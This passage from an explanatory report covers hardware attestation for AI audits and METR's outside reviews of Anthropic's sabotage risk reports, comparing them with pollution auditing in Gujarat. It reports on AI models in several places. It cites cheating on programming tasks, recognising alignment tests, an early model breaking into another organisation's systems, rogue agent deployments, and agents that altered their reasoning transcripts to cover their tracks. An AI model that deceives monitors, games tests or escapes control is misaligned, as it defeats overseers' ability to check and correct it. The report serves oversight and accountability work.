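3. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, a random number that it has not used before. The reply has to include this number, so nobody can pass off a report from last month, when the machine may have been running different software. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a mismatched number among the reasons for a failed check. Here the verifier has to trust only its own random numbers. (The toy that Cheryl Rofer imagined inspectors buying on the morning of the Parchin sampling would have served the same purpose.)
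4. The chip signs the measurements and the challenge together. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and asks NVIDIA whether the certificate has been revoked. It has to trust that nobody has extracted the key, or that NVIDIA would find out and revoke the certificate.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls these "golden" measurements, and NVIDIA signs and publishes them for its genuine products. A match means the GPU is running software that NVIDIA recognises. The verifier has to trust that this software has no serious flaw.

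Even people who work with these reports can find them hard to interpret. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer on NVIDIA's forum set out much the same sequence but was unsure what one group of measurements covered. (The driver is the program through which a computer operates its GPU.)

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the central processor produces a separate report, which contains a signed measurement of the software loaded into the protected area at launch. Once both reports pass, a model's owner can send in the key that decrypts the weights. Attestation typically happens once, at start-up.

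### How independent is the check?

In its overview of its attestation services, NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic and unmodified. The check is independent of the machine's owner but depends heavily on NVIDIA, which designs the chip, installs the key, writes the firmware and decides which measurements are good. NVIDIA also runs an online service that compares a system's measurements with reference values. A verifier can make the comparison on its own computer, but it still needs reference values that NVIDIA has signed. Intel describes its own service and NVIDIA's as two independent verifiers for a combined system, but NVIDIA's is the one that checks the GPU.

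*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives a more cautious account of attestation, in which the strength of the evidence depends on the trusted execution environment, how current the reference values are, and trust in the hardware maker's attestation services.

For a regulator checking an AI company, trusting NVIDIA is much better than trusting the company itself. NVIDIA has an interest in AI developers' success because it sells them chips, but helping one customer fake a report would endanger a product that it sells to many others. Rival governments would find it harder to trust NVIDIA. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that domestic regulators could rely on intermediaries such as cloud companies, but that an international agreement may have no intermediary that every party would trust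 with a close view of its AI work.

### A benchmark inside a protected machine

A GPU's report contains measurements of the chip's own software and settings, but no information about the AI model or its test scores, so a developer could present a flawless report from a machine that was running the wrong model. To tie the evidence to a particular model, a program inside the protected area has to hash the weights as they arrive and put that hash into the signed statement.

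In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a system that does this for AI benchmarks. It is meant for cases where the developer will not give its weights to the auditor, and the auditor will not give its questions to the developer because the developer could train its model to do well on them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) is also about this problem in safety audits.

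In the Cambridge system, both sides send their files into a trusted execution environment, and neither sees what the other sent. An audit works like this:

1. The environment starts from a published software image and generates new encryption keys. It then produces a signed report that identifies the software and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the report. They encrypt their files so that only this environment can open them.
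3. Inside, the software hashes the model, the test program and the questions. It runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area where code from either side cannot interfere with the rest of the system.
4. The environment signs a statement that links the overall score to all these hashes, and publishes it in a public log.

Customers could then check that they were using the audited model. The developer would load its model into another protected environment, which would compare the model's hash with the one in the audit record and stop if they differed. Each answer would come with a signed statement linking it to the model and the score.

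Such a system would have exposed the problem with Meta's Llama 4 announcement immediately, because the downloadable weights would have had a different hash from the version that produced the score. It would also catch honest mistakes, such as a company releasing the wrong version.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, a type of protected virtual machine in Amazon's cloud. The enclaves could not use GPUs and had limited memory, so the team chose a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising, and responses to toxic messages or attempts to get around its safeguards. For comparison, they ran the compressed model outside an enclave, and an uncompressed version on an ordinary cloud GPU.

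| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and a little over eight minutes on the GPU. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives this figure as 21.7, which is actually the ratio for the processor without an enclave.

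Most of the overhead came from running without a GPU. The enclave accounted for only about a twofold overhead, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to have a total overhead as low as fivefold. That estimate now looks pessimistic, as the 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that the encrypted link between processor and GPU slows a Llama model of the same size by under 7 per cent, and one with 70 billion parameters by almost nothing.

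NVIDIA tested a much larger model, Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, and found that confidential mode reduced throughput by between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent. Only two of its fourteen throughput results reached the 98 per cent of normal performance that the company advertises, but the average was about 96 per cent, so the slowdown is no longer a strong reason not to run a test this way.

Compression caused a subtler problem, because the score applied to the compressed model and a developer would often want to sell the full one. The Cambridge system can certify that the compressed model was made from the full one, and the team treats an audit of the compressed version as a valid approximation. But the full model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on general knowledge. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this partly to a difference in how much text the two set-ups could handle at once. Even so,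 a gap that large could decide the result of a test for a dangerous ability if the model were close to the limit. A confidential GPU with enough memory would avoid the problem for a small model.

The prototype also required everyone to trust Amazon, which supplied both the machines and the security technology. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people could choose which signature to trust. But the weights and questions would then be on every system, and a flaw in any one could leak both.

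### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

NVIDIA's reports describe the state of a machine when it starts. A regulator interested in AI training would want to know what thousands of chips did over several months. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose security hardware, called flexHEG for short, that could record this. They wrote the proposal for ARIA, a British government research agency.

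In this design, a small computer called a guarantee processor would sit next to the AI chip and monitor the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. A secure enclosure around both would protect them from physical interference. The processor's design would ideally be open source, so that governments that distrust one another could check it for hidden functions.

The guarantee processors would issue signed receipts showing which data the chips processed and how. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold would need to know little more than whether the total computation used for a model was below the threshold. The system could certify this from the receipts without revealing the exact total or how the company divided the work. For example, if three chips contributed 3, 4 and 5 units of computation to a model, their receipts would add up to 12 units, and the system could certify that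 the total was below 15.

Receipts could also include hashes of the training data, or show that a safety test ran on the right model. They could confirm that a chip had been idle. This would help with compute accounting, which tries to match declared work to all the computing a data centre could have done. If a claim was too complicated to check automatically, an auditor could examine detailed logs instead. Petrie and Aarne suggest supporting such audits by taking random memory snapshots, much as Shavit proposed, and storing their hashes securely in the hardware.

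#### The enclosure

A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether somebody has opened it, like the foil seal under the lid of a medicine bottle. A tamper-responsive enclosure destroys the secret keys, or even disables the chip, when its sensors detect a break-in. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past work. Tamper response would be needed if the hardware also had to enforce rules, such as blocking training above a limit, because an owner could otherwise break the enclosure and keep using the chip.

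To start quickly, they suggest borrowing the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear material. They acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think doing this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's chips would be difficult.

AI chips are harder to enclose than sample bags. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure. Chips also fail, and technicians ideally should not open a sealed unit to repair one. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be faster to design, but it would contain more chips that might need repair, and a single breach would expose them all.

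#### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027 because companies were planning enormous data centres for the second half of the decade. By their own estimates, that would be hard. Building the hardware into new chips might take one to four years, and those chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work. If a manufacturer had started when the proposal appeared in April 2025, the process would finish between late 2028 and early 2033.

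Adding parts to existing servers would be faster, and one candidate is the network card that connects chips to the rest of the data centre. Software that uses today's trusted execution environments would be faster still. Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were already working on training records backed by hardware keys.

### What is on sale and what is still a plan

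According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), one confidential virtual machine on NVIDIA's commercially available Blackwell chips can use up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links between them. The earlier Hopper generation also had an eight-GPU mode, but it did not encrypt those links.

Eight GPUs are enough for many tests of finished models but far too few for training the largest ones. Meta used 16,384 GPUs for the main phase of training Llama 3.1 405B, equivalent to 2,048 groups of eight. A signed report from each group would not by itself show how the groups had worked together to train one model.

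The feature is also mostly missing from the services through which people use advanced AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors' APIs it examined gave access to NVIDIA's confidential computing. Google's cloud rents out confidential virtual machines, but its API for its Gemini models did not offer the same protection. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential way of running their models. Customers of these services therefore had no hardware-signed evidence of which model had answered them.

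In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty proposed mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have production systems or working prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

| Mechanism | What exists | Ansari's rating for AI governance |
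|---|---|---|
| Signed reports from commercial chips | On sale from NVIDIA | Near-term, but requires R&D to withstand a state with physical access |
| Proof of a particular workload in a trusted execution environment | Small prototypes such as Attestable Audits | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG receipts | A proposal, plus one prototype that measures power use | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Proposals | Requires R&D |
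| Physical inspection of data centres | Established practice in other fields | Currently deployable |

The second rating is slightly harsh. Ansari's main reason is that confidential GPUs could not yet work in groups, which comes from Petrie and colleagues' April 2025 report. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper already describes the eight-GPU mode. But the rating is for systems strong enough for regulation, and Ansari's conclusion still holds for training runs that use thousands of chips.

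NVIDIA's H100 already has performance counters that track operations, and Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to meter training compute. However, NVIDIA switches the counters off in full confidential mode, because an outsider could use them to infer what the chip was doing. The mode that produces the most trustworthy reports therefore doesn't currently provide the operation counts that a compute regulator would want.

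### What a valid signature leaves open

Attestation is very good at linking a result to the model it describes. If the hardware is sound, a signed audit record establishes that a specific program ran specific questions on specific weights and produced the reported score. Few system cards offer anything comparable, so an outsider usually has to trust the company about which version it tested.

But attestation can't make up for a poor test. Suppose the benchmark consists of 500 chemistry questions from a school textbook, and the model answers every one safely. The environment signs the result, the signature is valid and the hashes match, but nobody has learned whether the model would help make a nerve agent. The signature may also make the test look more authoritative than it is.

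Attestation also would not stop a model from behaving well only because it recognises a test, even if the questions were secret. Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to make evaluations robust against a developer that trains its model to underperform. Receipts from training might reveal that the developer had done this, but checking them for it without exposing the developer's secrets would also be very hard.

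Hardware cannot verify everything about how a model is used. If a model is searching for security holes in a computer system, the chips cannot detect whether its user means to repair them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues also note that a company could combine several smaller models into one system. Each model might stay below a compute limit, and the chips might never run a workload that looked like the combined system.

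A signed report also covers only the machines that produced it. A company could run a fully attested project in one building and train an undeclared model in the next, on chips that issue no reports. Its declaration would then be incomplete even though the signed records were correct. Petrie and Aarne accept that a trusted execution environment makes records harder to falsify but does not stop a developer from running other software without it.

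### The developer still has the machine

A chip's signature protects the evidence only once the machine measures its software. It doesn't cover anything the developer did earlier, such as choosing which model to submit. The IAEA's containers and seals at Parchin had a similar limit. They could show whether anyone had opened a sample after the Iranian technicians closed it, but not which patch of wall the technicians had wiped.

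The chip covers more of the process than the seals did. At Parchin, the agency had to rely on video and GPS for the wiping. In a system like Attestable Audits, the protected environment both runs the test and seals the result, so nobody from the company handles the evidence in between.

An AI chip is more exposed than the sealed samples, which went to the IAEA's laboratories, out of Iran's reach. The chip may stay in the developer's building for years, and throughout that time its key has to remain secret from the people who control the doors, the security cameras and the repair staff. If they extracted the key, they could sign false reports that looked genuine.

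Researchers have shown that physical access to a machine can defeat some current protections. NVIDIA says confidential computing is meant to withstand software attacks and basic physical ones, such as attempts to read data as it travels between components. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope, and Ansari notes that this exclusion is usual for confidential computing.

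That limit is sensible for NVIDIA's intended product. A bank that rents a server wants to protect its data from the cloud company's software and from dishonest employees, and the cloud company has good reason to guard the building. But when a regulator checks an AI developer that owns its chips, the developer employs the guards. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud company has less opportunity to tamper with them, though the two may be close business partners.

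Petrie and Aarne judge that systems based on today's trusted execution environments are probably not secure against sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access. They think such systems may still be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat the hardware. Volkswagen hid its emissions-cheating software from American regulators for years, which is a reason for some caution. But an attack on the hardware would require specialised skills, and an employee who knew of it could report it.

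Ansari argues that protection for AI chips does not have to be perfect. It should make cheating cost an ordinary company more than complying, and ensure that an attack by a state leaves traces inspectors can find later. Even a state with excellent laboratories could not plausibly open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari sees a greater danger that a state might compromise the supply chain, so that every chip in a production run leaves the factory with the same hidden flaw.

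The argument from numbers works well for training, which needs thousands of chips, but less well for evaluations. A test that fits on eight GPUs needs only one server, and a developer that could tamper with a single machine might run the test on that one.

Tamper evidence also depends on inspection, because a regulator won't know about a broken seal in a locked data centre until an inspector sees it. The inspector also needs to know which chips should be there. Petrie and colleagues conclude that early versions of their system would probably require occasional physical inspections and a register of each device's owner and location.

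## Outside reviewers and auditors of AI developers

A chip can sign a statement that a particular model took a particular test, but someone still has to judge whether the test was good and whether the result supports the company's conclusions. Some AI developers now invite outside organisations to do this. The fullest public record comes from METR's reviews of the reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. METR, the non-profit evaluator that examined Anthropic's transcripts, mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but grew more critical of the evidence for them.

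### The first review, October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. They examined nine ways a model might do such harm, including doing deliberately poor safety research and copying itself out of the company's computers. They supported their conclusion with three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

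METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared: the complete report, a draft review by the company's internal critics, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR worked on the review for about two months.

METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked the company to confirm each one. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned thoughts. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read that text for signs of trouble. A model penalised for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it.

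Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider's request led the company to correct its account again in 2026, in the case of the missing transcripts.

Anthropic's answers on the list were only declarations, so METR tried to test them. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, since such employees will often contradict a false account. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. But by the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose understanding broadly matched Anthropic's answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the growth in its models' effective compute, a measure that accounts for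 improvements in training methods.

Anthropic cut some details from the public version, such as how it filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR compared the two versions, judged the cuts reasonable, and confirmed that the company had marked each one. This check is modest but useful, because readers can then trust that nothing else was cut.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It had three significant objections and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 before Anthropic revised the report. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might have simple misaligned thoughts without ever writing them down, and that the report's tests might then miss them. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

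### Two versions in early 2026

The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and again put the risk at very low but not negligible. METR received it on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the revised version.

METR's later *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* drops two significant objections and six minor ones that revisions to the report had addressed. But METR recommends that readers use its February review, which covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. The revisions presumably improved the report, but they also made it a worse guide to how carefully Anthropic reasons without outside feedback.

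For these reviews, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic attributed four of the cuts to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and thought that Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside. None of the removed passages had much influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

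One of METR's objections was to the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic had mainly relied on to decide that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher. According to the report, none of the 16 thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. But according to the model's system card, three had at first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. If Anthropic questioned only the employees who had given the worrying answers, the survey has the same flaw as Flint's lead figures, where officials seem to have looked for ineligible homes only among those with high readings.

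METR's other main objection was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the alignment tests as tests, and that these tests had missed some milder misbehaviour found elsewhere. For example, METR found the model cheating in more than 10 per cent of runs on one internal set of long programming tasks. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company.

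Anthropic privately told METR that there were methodological problems with a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence, but it covers only incidents that someone has noticed. In September, Anthropic disclosed that one of the four break-ins it had since found in its own hacking tests, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The break-in happened in a test, not in public use, so METR's statement was accurate.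 But neither METR nor Anthropic knew in March that the model had already gained access to another organisation's systems. In its 2025 review, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents.

### A higher rating and a harsher review

However, when METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger of AI automating AI research, it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

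Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also included Claude's review of the assessment, but this hardly counts as an outside opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

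Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the misalignment section in October, and their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a finding of low risk is weak evidence if the methods behind it might miss a higher one.

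Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time after seeing extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had written that threshold itself and had changed it since its previous risk report.

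Greater access did not settle the matter. In the heavily redacted assessment accompanying this review, METR wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos 5 and others |
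| Anthropic's rating of the risk | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| What Anthropic gave METR | Full report, internal review, written answers, one interview | Full report, internal review, written answers | Internal report only |
| Anthropic's power over METR's text | Review before publication | Redaction and veto | Redaction and veto |
| Support for METR's agreement besides the alignment tests | Limited abilities, earlier models | Weeks of public use without a major incident | Limited abilities |

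The last row is the most worrying. METR always relied mainly on the models being too weak to do great harm, or not having done any yet, rather than on proof that they were well behaved. The first reason becomes less persuasive as models become more capable.

### Reading a report, watching the work and running new tests

In most of these reviews, METR judged evidence that Anthropic had already produced. Reviewers can find weak arguments, contradictions and gaps this way, but they may be unable to tell if a company has recorded a result wrongly.

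Outsiders who watch an AI developer's testers can see which model the testers load, how hard they try, and whether they discard runs with unfavorable results. The IAEA tried something similar at Iran's Parchin site when it monitored the sampling remotely. Outsiders can also run their own tests, which lets them choose what to measure and keep the raw results.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR tested these models and also drew on an exercise in which a red team, a group that plays the attacker, had worked inside Anthropic. It wrote a private report for each company, then one public report.

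METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to detect and shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

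The pilot looked at companies at a particular time, not at models awaiting release, so it could cover models that a company used only internally.

Testers who run new tests must still trust the developer to some extent, because it could supply a weakened model or withhold useful tools. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance the company had seen internally. Hardware attestation might one day prove which model the testers had received, but it could not show that the company had told them about every useful tool.

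The pilot's terms were also generous to the companies. Any company could leave without METR announcing it, as long as it left before approving the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined, seen a damning private report and left, readers would never have found out. Companies could also redact their own information, and METR mentioned a redaction only where it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions.

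METR said that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this had affected the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a regulator or customer might have wanted. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

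### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

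Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). People with this access can notice things nobody thought to show them, as the IAEA's director general did inside the building at Parchin. Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

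Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

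METR's record partly answers the concern that it merely protects its friends. It called Anthropic's report far from adequate and told readers to prefer the version of its own review with more objections. But METR's close ties still make its objections more convincing than its agreement, much as a developer is more credible when it reports problems with its own model than when it reports none.

The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, because the law gives the supervisor the right to be there, whereas METR's right to be inside Anthropic comes from an agreement with the company.

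OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. No law required OpenAI to provide that access.

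### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Money can compromise an auditor just as friendship can, and unusually good evidence of how comes from Gujarat, India. The law there required many polluting factories to have yearly audits by private firms, which measured emissions and reported to the state's regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested what would happen if factories neither chose nor paid their auditors.

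The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the others as they were. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians revisited a random sample of the factories and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed more closely with the re-checks earned more.

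The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit, as would be expected if auditors wanted to please their clients without attracting attention.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

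The factories also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. If emissions followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a factory from the median to about the 42nd percentile. This may be the most encouraging result, because the auditors had no power to make factories pollute less. More accurate reports apparently led the factories to expect action from the regulator.

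### How far the comparison goes

AI developers still choose most of their own reviewers, as Gujarat's factories once did. The factories also paid their auditors, whereas METR has said that AI companies do not pay it for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. But a reviewer can also depend on access, and an AI evaluator that publishes too many embarrassing findings may not be given it again, much as a factory's auditor who reported too many violations risked losing a client. Anthropic's stated criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An organisation that mainly studies private AI systems may find it difficult to meet the operational criterion.

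Re-checking is probably the most transferable idea. Auditors in Gujarat knew that someone might measure the same chimney again. Nobody routinely repeats METR's work, and outsiders cannot repeat it where it relies on secret evidence. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but evaluators cannot check one another's work if each has a different subject. If two evaluators examined the same claim without consulting each other, their disagreements would be informative.

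Because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, the experiment does not show how much each change contributed, even in pollution auditing. For example, paying auditors from a central fund might have achieved little without the re-checks.

Auditing AI also differs from auditing factory pollution. A technician can measure particulates in a chimney with a standard instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. If two readings are far apart, somebody probably made a mistake or lied. But two honest experts can disagree about what the same evidence shows about a model's goals, as METR and Anthropic did. Random assignment works best with many auditors and many factories, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and few organisations are qualified to examine them. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory that failed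 its audit, while a critical METR review has no such consequence unless the company, its customers or a government decides to act on it.

### Levels, laws and standards

The word "audited" can describe anything from a week of questions to years of surveillance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that companies and the public can tell the difference. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute to promote such audits.

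AAL-1, the lowest level, is a time-limited audit of particular AI systems and resembles the better outside evaluations that companies already allowed when the paper appeared. At AAL-2 and AAL-3, auditors get progressively deeper access and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Rival governments might need this level before they could trust a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The highest levels still need technical work.

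On this scale, METR's review of a written report in October 2026 would rank near the bottom, and its team inside Anthropic could eventually reach a higher level. The scale measures how much confidence an audit can justify, so a company with no faults in an AAL-1 audit could still deserve less trust than one with a few faults in an AAL-3 audit.

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers, going further than California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Its law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and requires annual audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

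A legal duty partly addresses Gyges's objection, because a company cannot cancel an audit that the law requires. But Gujarat's audits were also required by law, and most of the factories that broke the particulate limit still passed. The value of the Illinois audits will depend heavily on who selects and pays the auditors and whether anyone checks their work.

Auditors also need agreed rules to audit against, as financial auditors have accounting rules. Without an equivalent for AI, an auditor may only be able to confirm that a developer followed its own framework, however weak that framework is. In September 2026, people in the industry were discussing a shared standards body that might supply the rules, but it was still a proposal. Developers have many of the experts such a body would need, but they also have the strongest interest in rules that are easy to meet.

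### Scarce experts and immature tests

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, worries that people talk about verification and auditing as if the science were further along than it is. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Good scores on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

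Some tests have also saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. According to the security commentary on Anthropic's August report, this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated research. An auditor could confirm every score on such a test without learning how capable the model was.

Too few people have the skills to do more than rely on the evidence developers supply. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, while Anthropic's own search for incidents covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The shortage also makes independent reviewers harder to find, since people who understand these systems have often worked, studied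 or lived with the people who build them.

AI tools can help a small team read a large archive, but investigators cannot yet depend on them. At a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called the tools that investigators had used to review agents' records "super, super unreliable", according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). The records may be unreliable too. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague, said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and modify the transcripts of their reasoning.

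Despite these problems, it makes sense to let outsiders in before the science improves. Chan also observed that the tests companies publish may not have reflected how they actually used their models, and reviewers inside a company can check that without any new theory of alignment. They can establish whether a safeguard was switched on, whether a survey changed after a follow-up, or whether a scan covered every file. For example, when METR asked about a scan of Anthropic's training tasks, it learned that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of them. Anthropic then had people review those tasks, and METR became less concerned.

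For the harder questions, Cotra proposes that outside investigators produce evidence instead of only verifying claims. They would form hypotheses about a risk, look for several ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could. Other companies could then copy methods that worked, which matters because competitors learn about each other's practices mostly from publications. Scientists with no stake in the industry could reach their own conclusions. Readers could also judge how good the evaluators were, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

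This approach would provide, at little cost, some of what the re-checks provided in Gujarat, but it depends on publication. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will prevent full openness, and notes that even METR's detailed report on the Hugging Face incident left out its prompts and code.
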